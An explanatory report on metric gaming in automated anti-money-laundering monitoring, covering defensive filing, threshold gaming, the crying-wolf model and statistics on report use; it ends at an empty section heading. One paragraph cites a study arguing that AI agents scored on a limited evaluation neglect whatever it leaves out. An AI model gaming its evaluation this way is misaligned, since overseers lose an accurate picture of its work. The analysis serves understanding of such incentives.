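# Metric gaming and defensive behaviour in automated financial crime detection

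## What automated monitoring does and what it is meant to achieve

Banks and other financial firms use automated transaction monitoring software to find payments that may involve money laundering, terrorist financing or related crime. Money laundering means moving criminal proceeds through the financial system until they appear to come from a legitimate source. The software picks out activity for a person to examine, but it cannot establish that anyone committed a crime. If the firm then suspects a crime, it must send a confidential suspicious activity report to the country's financial intelligence unit, the national body that receives and analyses these reports. The American unit is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 182 such units belong to the Egmont Group, their international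 network.

The American system grew out of the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Banks must file a currency transaction report for any cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not anything looks wrong. Suspicious activity reports, which took their present form in April 1996, depend on judgement instead. FinCEN's *First Review of the Suspicious Activity Reporting System* (1998) explains that bank staff are more likely than civil servants to notice when a transaction makes no commercial sense, so their suspicions should be more useful to investigators than a bulk record of routine cash transactions.

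Critics say that banks have since tuned their systems more to satisfy supervisors than to stop crime. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what information each person involved can see, so it helps to follow a single transaction from the branch counter to the investigator.

### One deposit, from branch to investigator

Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $9,500 in cash into a business account on a Monday and nearly the same amount that Thursday. Neither deposit requires a currency transaction report, because each is under $10,000. The restaurant may have had a good week, or the owner may be structuring, which means splitting transactions to stay under a reporting threshold. Structuring is itself a ground for suspicion.

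The bank made its first relevant judgement when the owner opened the account. US rules oblige it to understand the purpose of the relationship and to build a customer risk profile, a duty that FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), issued against Bank of America, restates. A restaurant with steady cash takings should get a different rating from a consultancy that suddenly handles banknotes. The rating matters later because the bank can apply stricter detection rules to riskier groups. (These requirements may change: FinCEN proposed revisions in November 2026, as the FDIC (2026), a federal bank supervisor, announced.)

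Next, software compares the deposits with a rule or a model. *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners use, published by the FFIEC (the council of federal bank supervisors), describes typical rules. One picks out cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and would catch the restaurant owner. Another looks for deposits of around $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. The chapter also describes a bank that tries to detect structuring with a filter that only daily cash above $10,000 can trigger. This filter would miss the owner, because people who structure deposits avoid exceeding that amount. More adaptive systems compare customers with their own history or with similar customers, and a machine-learning model may produce a risk score. In every system, someone at the bank has to choose an alert threshold, the amount, count or score above which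 the system raises an alert.

The alert goes to a reviewer, who sees the account history, the customer file and whatever turns up in commercial databases and internet searches. The reviewer does not normally see the owner's accounts at other banks, or whether another bank has already reported the same person. US firms can register to share such information, and more than 7,200 have. But FinCEN counted only about 65,000 reports in fiscal year 2025 that mentioned this sharing, a little over one per cent of the total.

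An alert flags activity for review before anyone has judged it suspicious. FFIEC points out that an inheritance or a house sale can trigger one, and the 30-day reporting deadline starts only when a review has concluded that the activity is suspicious. The reviewer closes the alert if the explanation is ordinary. Otherwise, it becomes a case, and a designated person or committee decides whether to report the activity.

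The legal test at that point is fairly undemanding. The bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the activity has no apparent lawful purpose and the bank can find no reasonable explanation for it. The bank does not have to identify or prove the crime. Staff write a narrative of what they saw and normally record why they filed or chose not to, though the manual now refers examiners to newer guidance, from October 2025, on recording those reasons. The work before this point is easy to overlook. When FinCEN (2020) invited comments on a new estimate of the reporting burden, it described six stages, from running the monitoring system to filing the report. Money Laundering News' *Federal Register Notice Implicates Debate Over BSA Reporting Burden* noted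 that the cost estimates covered only the last three, which did not include reviewing alerts.

FinCEN stores the report in a database that 464 federal, state and local agencies can search. Their investigators can compare reports from many institutions and check them against police or tax records, which no bank can do. The IRS, whose criminal investigators use the database heavily, runs or takes part in review teams in 94 federal judicial districts. These teams select usable reports and assign the leads. The restaurant owner is not told about the report because the bank is not allowed to reveal that it exists.

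An early case shows what the reporting system is meant to achieve. After thieves took $17 million from a vault in Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1997, a bank teller reported a customer who had asked how much cash she could deposit before the bank had to file a form. A second bank refused to exchange $200,000 of her cash for a bank cheque and reported her too. The FBI already had an informant's account of her circle's lavish spending, and FinCEN credits the banks' reports with giving agents a paper trail. The teller acted without software, and neither report was much use until someone combined it with the other evidence.

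A bank seldom learns that its report was used in a case like that. In the same 1998 review, officials wrote that no reporting system can be effective "unless information flows from as well as to the government". Two decades later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this feedback. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) found that feedback on individual institutions' reports was irregular and reached relatively few of them. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that FinCEN had little to pass on because law enforcement agencies largely did not record how they used the reports or whether the reports affected the outcome of a case. Congress had asked the Department of Justice for those statistics, but none of the agencies the department contacted supplied them.

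The Justice Department's next annual report contained more statistics, GAO now lists its recommendations as implemented, and the IRS announced a feedback partnership with financial firms in March 2025. But a bank cannot learn from aggregate statistics whether its report on the restaurant owner was useful. A subpoena, or a police request to keep the account open, shows the bank that somebody is interested, but not whether the owner was guilty.

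### Errors a bank can count and errors it cannot

A false positive is an alert on innocent activity, and a false negative is criminal activity that raised no alert. A bank needs to know who the criminals are to apply either term, and it mostly lacks that information.

So banks use substitute measures. They treat an alert as a false positive if the reviewer closed it without a suspicious activity report, and they track the conversion rate, the share of alerts that lead to one. Machine-learning systems rely on the same substitute, because the label (the recorded outcome a model learns to predict) is usually whether the bank filed a report. The main check for false negatives is below-threshold testing, in which staff review a sample of activity that raised no alert, but the result still depends on a reviewer's opinion.

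Some invented numbers show why this matters. Imagine a bank with 500 launderers among its customers, which raises its alert threshold:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Reports filed | 1,000 | 800 |
| Conversion rate | 10% | 20% |
| Launderers who raise an alert (unknown to the bank) | 200 | 120 |

The workload falls by more than half and the conversion rate doubles, but the number of launderers who pass unnoticed rises from 300 to 380. If the 6,000 lost alerts had contained no launderers, the first three rows would look the same, and the change would have been sensible tuning. Below-threshold testing would help a little. A reviewer who sampled 200 of the lost alerts should find six or seven that deserved a report, which is a warning sign but doesn't show how many launderers were missed.

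FinCEN and the federal banking agencies accept, in the FFIEC chapter, that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction that passes through it, so they do not ask for zero false negatives. A missed launderer therefore does not prove bad faith or even a bad system. The important questions are why the bank missed the launderer and whether it had a way of finding out.

### What the law is for and what an examiner can check

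The Bank Secrecy Act is meant to combat money laundering, terrorist financing and other illicit finance, according to the April proposal for new programme rules (FinCEN, 2026). When Congress overhauled the Act at the start of 2021, it said it wanted banks to use their resources in ways that made better law enforcement outcomes more likely.

An examiner can observe how many alerts a bank's staff cleared, how old the backlog is, whether reports were filed within 30 days, whether the narratives are complete, and whether management wrote down a rationale for each threshold, but nobody can observe a prevented crime on the bank's books. The bank can also count the examiner's findings. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards in this field, assesses whether a country's measures are effective separately from whether they comply with its standards. Its latest evaluation of the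 United States, FATF (2026), covered both.

FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to focus on whether the bank has a sound process for making it. It says examiners should not criticise a bank that followed its own procedures and decided against filing, unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. It is hard to think of a fairer rule, given how little anyone knows about the truth of a case at that stage. The rule also means that a bank's regulatory defensibility (how well its conduct would stand up if a supervisor or court examined it) depends at least as much on the record of the decision as on the decision itself.

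*Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine* (Meizlish, 2026) reported the penalty for failures between 2018 and 2025. In such civil cases, the government can establish that a bank acted wilfully by showing reckless disregard, without proving that the bank knew it was breaking the law. By contrast, when a bank files a report, the law protects it from civil liability to the customer. Supervisors proposed in 2026 to focus on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), but these were still proposals in October.

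### Three behaviours, two claims

Critics accuse banks of defensive filing, threshold gaming and de-risking. Defensive filing means reporting activity that the bank does not really suspect, to protect itself from later blame. For example, a reviewer may believe that the restaurant simply had a good week but file a report anyway because filing is the safe option. Threshold gaming means setting the alert threshold to produce a number of alerts that existing staff can clear, and justifying the choice afterwards. FFIEC expects banks to base their thresholds on their risks and their staffing on the volume of work. De-risking means refusing or ending business with a whole category of customers, such as restaurants that take mostly cash, instead of managing the risk of each one. Closing one account after repeated reports is not de-risking, and banks are supposed to have criteria for doing so.

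Each of these could be a form of metric gaming, which means improving a measured quantity without improving the thing it stands for, or while harming it. Defensive filing increases the number of reports, while threshold gaming reduces the number of alerts. A bank can do both by suppressing alerts at the start and then readily filing reports on those that remain. Both practices raise the conversion rate, so a high conversion rate is weak evidence of good detection.

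The charge also combines two claims that need separate tests. The first is that firms respond to what supervisors measure or penalise. Data on firms can in principle settle this, for example by showing whether reports jump after a fine or whether thresholds move when the backlog grows. The second is that this response weakens crime prevention. Testing that requires an independent measure of crime, or at least of what investigators found useful, and such data are much scarcer. Firms can respond to penalties without weakening crime prevention. A bank that fears a fine may repair a broken filter, hire investigators and catch more launderers.

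Useless reports can also arise without gaming, most obviously from honest uncertainty. "Reason to suspect" is a low bar, and two careful reviewers could disagree about the restaurant owner. A system that works as the law intends will produce many reports about innocent people, so a useless report is not necessarily a defensive one. The difference is whether the reviewer suspected anything, which the database does not record.

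Limited staff could explain much of what looks like threshold gaming. If a team can't review everything and the system ranks activity well, working down from the top until time runs out is reasonable triage. It is less clear how far a staff shortage excuses a large bank. GAO estimated that the direct cost of complying with the Act was about 2 per cent of operating expenses for the smaller institutions it reviewed and under 1 per cent for the larger ones, which suggests that large banks partly choose how many staff to assign.

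Growth in reporting does not show which of these explanations is correct. GAO's 2010 *Bank Secrecy Act* testimony reports that filings by banks and similar institutions rose from about 163,000 in 2000 to 732,000 in 2008. Fear of blame would produce such a rise, but so would better software or more crime.

Weak profit motives are the rival explanation for missed laundering that should most worry critics of measurement. A bank often loses its own money to fraud and hears from the victims within days. A launderer's account, by contrast, earns the bank fees, and most of the harm falls on people who are not its customers. The bank therefore has little commercial reason to look hard, and would miss launderers even if nobody measured its work. Where this is the main problem, fewer metrics would mean less detection, because the prospect of an examination may be what keeps the bank looking.

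## Economic models of excessive reporting

Making a bank more afraid of punishment may not lead to more detection, even if the prospect of an examination keeps it looking for launderers. In the formal model in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006), a bank that fears fines enough looks hard at its customers and then reports so many of them that the reports become useless. The journal version (Takáts, 2011) makes the same argument.

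### The crying-wolf model

The model has one bank, one government and one transaction, which is laundering with probability α. Events run in this order:

1. The bank decides whether to monitor, at a cost m. If it does, it receives a signal, high or low, that matches the truth with probability δ (more than a half).
2. The bank decides whether to report, at a filing cost c. Without a signal it has nothing to put in a report and cannot file one.
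3. The government sees only whether a report exists, and chooses its investigation effort I. Effort is the probability of discovering the truth, and it costs kI². The government can set one level, I₁, for reported transactions and another, I₀, for unreported ones.
4. If the government finds laundering, it prosecutes. This is worth ρh to society, where h is the harm from laundering and ρ is the share of that harm a prosecution prevents. If the bank had not reported the transaction, it pays a fine F.

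The bank never pays a penalty for reporting an innocent customer, and most of what follows depends on that.

A high signal occurs with probability H = αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ), and a low one with probability L = 1 − H. By Bayes' rule, the chance of laundering is β₁ = αδ/H after a high signal and β₀ = α(1 − δ)/L after a low one. If the bank reports only high signals, the government can infer the signal from whether it receives a report. It then raises its effort, I, until the marginal cost (2kI) equals the marginal expected gain (the chance of laundering times ρh). This gives I₁ = β₁ρh/2k after a high signal and I₀ = β₀ρh/2k after a low one.

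For the bank to report only high signals, the fine F must not be too large. The restaurant owner's deposits look like the result of a good week, which is a low signal. If the bank doesn't report them, it faces an expected fine of β₀I₀F, whereas reporting costs c. It therefore stays silent only if β₀I₀F ≤ c.

The bank must also find monitoring worthwhile. If it doesn't monitor, it can't report anything, and its expected fine is αI₀F. Monitoring and reporting the high signals removes a share δ of that exposure, but costs m plus the filing cost on a share H of transactions. This puts a lower limit on F. Selective reporting therefore requires:

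(Hc + m) / (αδI₀) ≤ F ≤ c / (β₀I₀)

Above the upper limit, the bank also files reports on transactions with low signals. It then reports every transaction, so the government learns nothing from a report beyond the α it started with.

### A worked example

Let α = 0.1, δ = 0.9, c = 1, m = 2, k = 40 and ρh = 131.2. Far fewer than one in ten real transactions involve laundering, but setting α at 0.1 keeps the arithmetic simple.

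Out of 100 transactions, the bank sees 18 high signals, nine on launderers and nine on innocent customers. Of the 82 low signals, one is on a launderer. The probability of laundering is therefore 50% after a high signal (β₁) and about 1.2% after a low one (β₀). The government investigates with effort 0.82 after a report and 0.02 without one. The lower limit on the fine is (0.18 + 2)/(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.02), or about 1,211, and the upper limit is 1/((1/82) × 0.02), or 4,100.

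| Fine | What the bank does | Reports that concern laundering | Laundering that the government prosecutes | Net social benefit per transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 148 | Does not monitor or report | No reports | 16% | 1.1 |
| 1,211 to 4,100 | Reports high signals only | 50% | 74% | 2.7 |
| Above 4,100 | Reports everything | 10% | 16% | −1.9 |

The last column is the gain from prosecutions minus the costs of investigation, monitoring and filing. Reporting everything produces the same number of prosecutions as reporting nothing, but costs the bank 3 per transaction.

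For fines between 148 and 1,211, neither silence nor selective reporting is stable. When the bank is silent, the government investigates unreported transactions with effort 0.164, and the fine is enough to make monitoring worthwhile for the bank. Once the bank reports selectively, the government cuts that effort to 0.02, and the same fine is no longer enough.

Takáts thought American data fitted this pattern. FinCEN's fines for reporting failures grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual filings rose by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. This support is weak, because prosecutions began falling three years before FinCEN issued its first such fine (although other penalties were already rising), and prosecutors' priorities changed after September 2001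 for reasons unrelated to report quality. Bank staff do recognise the behaviour. *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?* (2025) reports that compliance officers at several banks call such filings "defensive reports" or "cover-my-ass reports".

### Lower fines, or a fee for each report

The simplest remedy in the model is to cut the fine until it is back inside the range. Takáts also suggested a safe harbour, a period in which supervisors promise not to fine a bank that has reported well.

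He also concluded, more surprisingly, that fines should be lower when laundering does more harm, because in such cases the government investigates unreported transactions harder, which by itself makes it riskier for the bank not to report. If ρh rises by a fifth in the example, the workable range of fines drops to roughly 1,009 to 3,417, and a fine of 4,000, which was acceptable before, now leads to indiscriminate reporting. On this reasoning, the higher penalties of the Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, were a mistake.

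The other remedy is to charge the bank for each report. A fee has the same effect as a higher c, discouraging the bank from filing on a low signal. The government can return the money to the industry as a whole, since the fee only has to change the bank's decision at the margin. If the fee is too large, however, the bank does better to stop monitoring and risk the fine. With a fine of 3,000, the bank reports selectively as long as the total cost of a report to the bank is between about 0.73 and 18.9, and stops monitoring above that range.

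The UK government planned a levy on regulated firms to fund work against money laundering, and consulted on whether to link each firm's bill to the number of reports it filed. HM Treasury's *Economic Crime (Anti-Money Laundering) Levy* (2021) rejected the link because it could discourage reporting and penalise good compliance. The SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, had the same concern. The government based the levy on revenue instead.

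Takáts intended the fee to discourage some reports, so the objection that it would do so doesn't refute him. In his model the fee removes the weak reports first, because the threat of a fine for not reporting is much greater after a high signal. But the fine and the fee must both be the right size, and no government knows α, δ or m. An official who has to guess might reasonably prefer too many reports to too few. The model is most useful here, because in the example a fine that is too high leaves society worse off than no fine at all.

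### What happens when filing gets cheaper

The lower limit on the fine can exceed the upper one, and then no fine produces selective reporting. Rearranging the two limits gives the condition for avoiding this:

m ≤ c(1 − α)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ)

In the example, monitoring can cost at most 7.2 times as much as filing, so with m at 2, c must be at least about 0.28. This is because the fine must be large enough to make monitoring worth its cost, and if filing is nearly free, a fine that large also makes it worth filing on everyone.

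When Takáts wrote, FinCEN estimated that a report took between half an hour and three hours to complete, and he expected technology to reduce that time. Suppose software, such as a language model that drafts the narrative, cuts c from 1 to 0.1 and changes nothing else. The lower limit on the fine barely changes, to 1,121, but the upper limit falls to 410, so no fine can produce selective reporting. With fines alone, the government's best option is to set none and investigate without the bank's help. A fee of about 0.18 per report would be just enough to make selective reporting possible again, but only at a fine of about 1,139. A larger fee would leave more room for error in setting the fine.

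Software also reduces the cost of monitoring, and the outcome depends on which cost falls faster. If both costs halve, selective reporting remains possible, but only with a fine between roughly 606 and 2,050. A supervisor who kept the fine at 3,000 would then cause over-reporting.

Better detection has the opposite effect. If precision δ improves from 0.90 to 0.92, the range rises and widens to about 1,499–6,659, because a low signal is now a better reason not to file a report. (The 2006 text says the lower limit falls as precision improves, but its formula gives a rise here.) In the model, the risk of defensive filing therefore comes from automating the paperwork faster than the judgement behind it, not from automation as such.

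### Accuracy against deterrence

Takáts assumes that the amount of laundering is fixed. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) instead lets would-be launderers respond to the bank's behaviour, which makes a larger number of poor-quality reports look less wasteful.

In their model, the bank combines everything it has seen about a transaction into one number, which tends to be higher for guilty customers than for innocent ones. The bank files a report when the number exceeds a threshold. Let G be the share of guilty customers who fall below the threshold, and N the share of innocent customers who do. Laundering money raises a person's chance of being reported from 1 − N to 1 − G. If S is the expected sanction after a report, laundering is worthwhile only when the extra profit exceeds S(N − G). The laundering rate in the model is 1 − S(N − G).

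Deterrence is therefore strongest where the gap between N and G is widest. This happens at the threshold where the bell curves for guilty and innocent customers cross, which Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues call the gold standard. Raising the threshold slightly from there spares innocent customers and misses guilty ones at equal rates, so total errors fall if most customers are innocent. The most accurate threshold is also the best deterrent only if exactly half of all transactions are laundering when deterrence is strongest. If laundering is rarer, a bank that aims for accuracy will set its threshold too high for the best deterrence.

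To see how large the conflict can be, suppose that the evidence averages +1 for guilty customers and −1 for innocent ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Suppose also that sanctions keep laundering at 10% of transactions when the threshold is at the crossing point.

| | Threshold at 0 (strongest deterrence) | Threshold at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions the bank misjudges | 16% | 11% |
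| Reports that concern laundering | 37% | 69% |
| Transactions that are laundering | 10% | 18% |

A financial intelligence unit would see the quality of reports nearly double without knowing that laundering had nearly doubled too, or that the reports look better partly because there is more laundering to find.

The result depends on some convenient assumptions. The sanction S falls on customers and the bank pays no fine, so banks in the model simply try to be accurate, and it cannot explain why a bank would file defensively. The model also applies the same expected sanction to everyone the bank reports, guilty or innocent. If the authorities clear most innocent people, deterrence favours an even lower threshold and still more reports. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues also assume that the financial intelligence unit sorts true reports from false ones perfectly, which removes the dilution that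 worried Takáts. Each model leaves out the main harm in the other, and the choice between them depends on how well investigators cope with the volume of reports. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues read the Italian data as a sign of crying wolf, whereas *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that inspections did not increase only low-quality reports.

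### Agents with several tasks

An examiner can count the alerts that a bank's staff clear, but cannot measure how well the staff understand a customer. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how to pay people when only part of their work can be measured. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing.

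Suppose task 1 is measurable, task 2 is not, and the agent does not mind risk. The best reward for an extra unit of task 1 is then B₁ − B₂(C₁₂/C₂₂), where B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra unit of effort on each task, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of effort on task 2 that each extra unit of task 1 displaces. If the tasks compete for the same hours and the unmeasured one matters more, the best reward can be zero or negative. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a flat wage is best when the job is worthless without the unmeasured task and effort moves freely between tasks, because any reward for the measured task then draws all the effort to it.

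Applied to banks, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is an argument against penalising late filings heavily when nobody assesses the quality of investigations. Their preferred solution is to split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the others to someone on a flat wage. A bank could separate the staff who meet filing deadlines from those who investigate. Takáts borrowed the idea for his fee because a bank has to both monitor and choose what to report, and a fine alone may not give it the right incentives for both.

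The flat-wage result assumes that the agent will do a fair amount of good work without reward. This is plausible for a teacher and for many investigators, but less so for a bank that earns fees from the launderer's account. If the bank would do nothing without an incentive, removing the penalty for late filing gains nothing.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the same logic to AI agents with a limited budget of effort. Wang and Huang prove that if an agent's behaviour responds at all to its evaluation, it will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out. Much of this follows directly from the assumption that the score adds weight to the measured tasks. The proof does not show how large the neglect would be in a monitoring system scored on, say, its conversion rate.

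### How far the assumptions hold

Takáts's model has only one transaction, so the cost of investigating a report doesn't depend on how many others have arrived. Reports lose value only because they stop distinguishing suspicious customers from the rest. A real unit with a fixed staff would also face a backlog, so excessive reporting would harm its work sooner. But a database also lets investigators combine reports, as the Charlotte vault case showed, so some reports that look excessive individually are worth having. With the figures from the worked example, one bank's high signal implies a 50% chance of laundering, and independent high signals from two banks imply 90%.

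Models with several banks can predict too little reporting rather than too much. In *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026), competing banks share risk assessments, but the bank that flags a customer bears the compliance cost while its rivals share the benefit. In simulations of anti-money-laundering work, compulsory sharing without better incentives achieved 56% of the best possible welfare, compared with 54% without sharing.

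Ni and colleagues also model a scheme in which banks report a probability instead of a yes or no. A scoring rule sets each bank's payment by how close its estimate comes to the verified outcome, so that an honest estimate earns the most on average. This raised welfare to 87% of the best possible. However, the scheme needs verified outcomes, which banks rarely get.

Real suspicious activity reports are somewhere in between, because a reader can tell a strong narrative from a weak one. If a bank honestly marked its reports as high or low suspicion, the government could set the weak ones aside, and over-reporting would waste money without hiding the launderers. The bank has no reason to mark them dishonestly as long as any report protects it from a fine. If supervisors began to punish banks for marking a launderer as low suspicion, banks would mark everything high and the original problem would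 return. Takáts's all-or-nothing outcome also results partly from the model having only two signals. No real bank reports every transaction, and with finer signals, reports would probably lose value gradually as fines rise.

The assumption that banks face no penalty for false positives roughly matches American law. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, note that the Patriot Act expanded protection from liability for firms that report. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues think a false report can still harm a bank's reputation, but a customer who never learns of the report has little to complain about unless the bank also closes the account.

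*Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) models how an automated system should set its alert threshold when both misses and false alarms have a cost. The system flags a transaction when the expected cost of missing it exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the system should flag any transaction with more than a 1% chance of being illicit. The bank in Takáts's model has a similar cut-off, c/(I₀F), which is about 1.2% at a fine of 4,100. A low cut-off therefore does not prove gaming, because society may prefer many false alarms to one miss. However, the 2026 model's loss combines regulatory penalties with the burden of investigation, so a system could minimise it by protecting the firm.

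The model also simplifies the fine by applying it to each launderer a bank misses. Takáts acknowledges that the law punishes banks for inadequate procedures, but he argues that supervisors judge the procedures by what they failed to catch. To the extent that examiners look at the process instead, an extra report protects the bank less than it does in the model.

Finally, the model assumes that the bank cannot turn the customer away. Suppose instead that it would drop any customer whose account earned less than it cost to monitor. Under selective reporting, the expected cost per transaction, including fines, rises from about 2.4 at the lowest workable fine to 3 at the highest. Larger fines leave it at 3, because the bank can always protect itself by reporting everything. Defensive filing is thus an alternative to dropping the customer, and a fee per report makes it more expensive. The fee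 would add most to the cost of serving customers who often trigger high signals, including innocent ones with cash businesses. A government that introduced the fee to improve reports might therefore lead banks to close accounts like the restaurant owner's.

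## Counts, uses and quality of suspicious activity reports

Takáts's model predicts that banks facing excessive fines will file more reports and that each one will be less useful to investigators. American firms sent FinCEN a record 4.105 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, 8 per cent more than in 2024, according to the FinCEN data in Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025*. It is much harder to find out whether the reports have become less useful.

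### How many reports firms file

The total depends on what one counts. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025* gives 4.8 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. That is 700,000 more than the 4.1 million total, too large a gap to be explained by a three-month difference in the period. Butler (2026), in *More SARs, not better ones*, argues that published figures cover original reports only. When suspicious activity continues, the bank files a further report under the original identification number, and these continuing reports make up roughly 15 per cent of filings. Corrections and amendments add another 5 per cent. Adding a fifth to 4.1 million gives 4.9 million, so the larger total probably includes them, although Butler believes that no FinCEN figure does. Another possible cause is that FinCEN's online tool, *Suspicious Activity Report Statistics (SAR Stats)* (2020), leaves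 out blank and unknown fields, according to its notes.

The choice of series affects the trend as well as the level. The smaller series grew by 8 per cent in 2025. The larger one grew from 4.7 million to 4.8 million, which is at most about 4 per cent after allowing for rounding.

Filings have clearly grown over the longer term, but much of the growth came from requiring more industries to file. GAO reported in 2009 that annual filings rose from about 163,000 in 2000 to 1.25 million in 2007. Banks and credit unions accounted for less than half of the increase. Most of the rest came from money services businesses, such as money transmitters, which filed no reports in 2000 and 578,000 in 2007, after the Patriot Act had led FinCEN to extend the duty to more industries. Filings then rose again among firms that already had the duty. FinCEN counted 2.75 million reports in 2019 and 4.37 million in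 2022, an increase of 59 per cent.

A few very large banks account for much of these totals. Butler, citing FinCEN's data for 2019, writes that the top four banks file more reports in a day than 80 per cent of the others file in ten years. A policy change at one of them could therefore affect the national figure more than changes in filing habits at thousands of community banks.

Other countries report at very different rates. The British unit, part of the National Crime Agency, received about 870,000 reports in the year to March 2024. Germany's received about 266,000 in 2024, down from about 323,000 the year before, and Switzerland's received about 15,000, up by more than a quarter. These figures equal roughly 13 reports per thousand residents in Britain, 12 in the United States, three in Germany and fewer than two in Switzerland. The rates are a poor guide to how much laundering each country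 has, because Swiss law has traditionally required a well-founded suspicion, a stricter test than the British or American one, and countries also differ in what they count as one report.

Officials and bankers whom GAO interviewed for its 2009 report most often attributed the growth to automated monitoring, which detects far more unusual activity than staff can, and to the public penalties of 2004 and 2005. Filings by banks and credit unions rose by 37 per cent from 2004 to 2005, but the timing does not show which factor caused the growth. To separate the two effects, researchers have to compare banks that faced more supervision with similar banks that faced less.

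### What counts as using a report

Official statistics on use can make the same reports look indispensable or almost worthless. In fiscal year 2025, 38.8 per cent of active investigations in the FBI's Complex Financial Crime Program had a link to a suspicious activity report or a currency transaction report. The subjects of the programme's investigations appeared in 14,167 suspicious activity reports that year. FinCEN lists four other FBI programmes, and adding theirs brings the number to about 20,100, or 0.4 per cent of all the suspicious activity reports filed. The higher figure is a share of investigations and the lower one a share of reports. (The FBI has other programmes, and other agencies use the database too, so 0.4 per cent is not the overall rate of use.)

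Several bodies have tried to measure use more broadly. GAO's 2020 report on the Bank Secrecy Act drew on FinCEN's access records and a survey sent to 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, about 57 per cent of whom replied. The IRS's criminal investigation arm publishes yearly statistics, most recently in *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026). FinCEN surveys the people who search its database. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 how many reports member states' authorities took further. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a trade association of large American banks, published a survey of 19 banks that had filed about 640,000 reports the previous year.

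| Source | What counts as use | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI officials, in GAO (2020) | The FBI's software searched the report | All Bank Secrecy Act reports | 100% |
| FinCEN, in GAO (2020) | A law enforcement agency reviewed the report | All suspicious activity reports filed | At least 60% |
| Europol (2017) | The authorities investigated further | Reports that EU countries received | About 10% |
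| Bank Policy Institute (2018) | Law enforcement followed up with the bank | Reports by banks that tracked this | Median of 4% |
| GAO (2020) | The investigator used any Bank Secrecy Act report, 2015–2018 | Investigators at six agencies | 72% |
| IRS (2026) | The main subject had a Bank Secrecy Act filing | Investigations opened | 88.6% |
| IRS (2026) | The investigation began with such a filing | Investigations opened | 11.7% |
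| FinCEN (2026) | The user found the data valuable | About 1,400 survey respondents | 91% |

Only the first four rows have reports as the denominator, so only they are relevant to how many reports are wasted. In those rows, the share of reports counted as used falls from 100 per cent to 4 per cent as the definition of use becomes stricter. A computer that compares every report with a list of suspects has in some sense used them all, but that does not help a bank decide whether to report the restaurant owner.

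The 60 per cent figure is more informative. FinCEN's system can record whether someone at an agency with direct access viewed or downloaded a report. Currency transaction reports require no suspicion, and according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to access only about 5.4 per cent of those filed from 2014 to 2023. Investigators thus seem to look at a far larger share of the reports that rest on judgement, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that suspicious activity reports have lost all their meaning. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods and because review teams routinely go through newly filed suspicious activity reports, so a view may mean only that somebody glanced at the report.

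The IRS figures are weaker evidence than they look. The 88.6 per cent includes currency transaction reports, which any business with large cash takings will accumulate. The figure for suspicious activity reports alone is 79.7 per cent, and a report may have added nothing to the case. The IRS also gives a conviction rate of 98 per cent for cases with such filings, but this means little without the rate for cases that had none. The 11.7 per cent of investigations that began with a filing is a better measure of new leads, and about nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report. If the agency opened 3,000 investigations in a year, a little over 300 would have begun with a suspicious activity report, compared with 4.8 million reports filed.

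FinCEN's survey of users deserves the least weight. The previous year's version received just over 1,400 responses, when the portal had more than 12,000 users, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). People who find a database useful are probably more willing to answer questions about it. FinCEN acknowledges the problem in a footnote, and GAO warned in 2024 that the surveys may not be reliable. GAO's own survey was larger and had a much better response rate. It also asked about alternatives, and at least 74 per cent of those who used the reports said they had no other source for the information or only a less efficient one. But many of its headline results combine "almost always", "frequently" and "occasionally", so they group a detective who occasionally found a relevant report over four years with one who almost always did.

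The Bank Policy Institute's 4 per cent figure has the opposite bias, because a bank can count only the cases in which law enforcement contacts it. If an agent learns from a report that a suspect has a second business and follows that lead elsewhere, the bank has no record of it. Both sides also have a stake in the answer, since the institute's members pay for the system and want it reformed, while the agencies that praise the reports get them free.

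### Why an unused report may still matter

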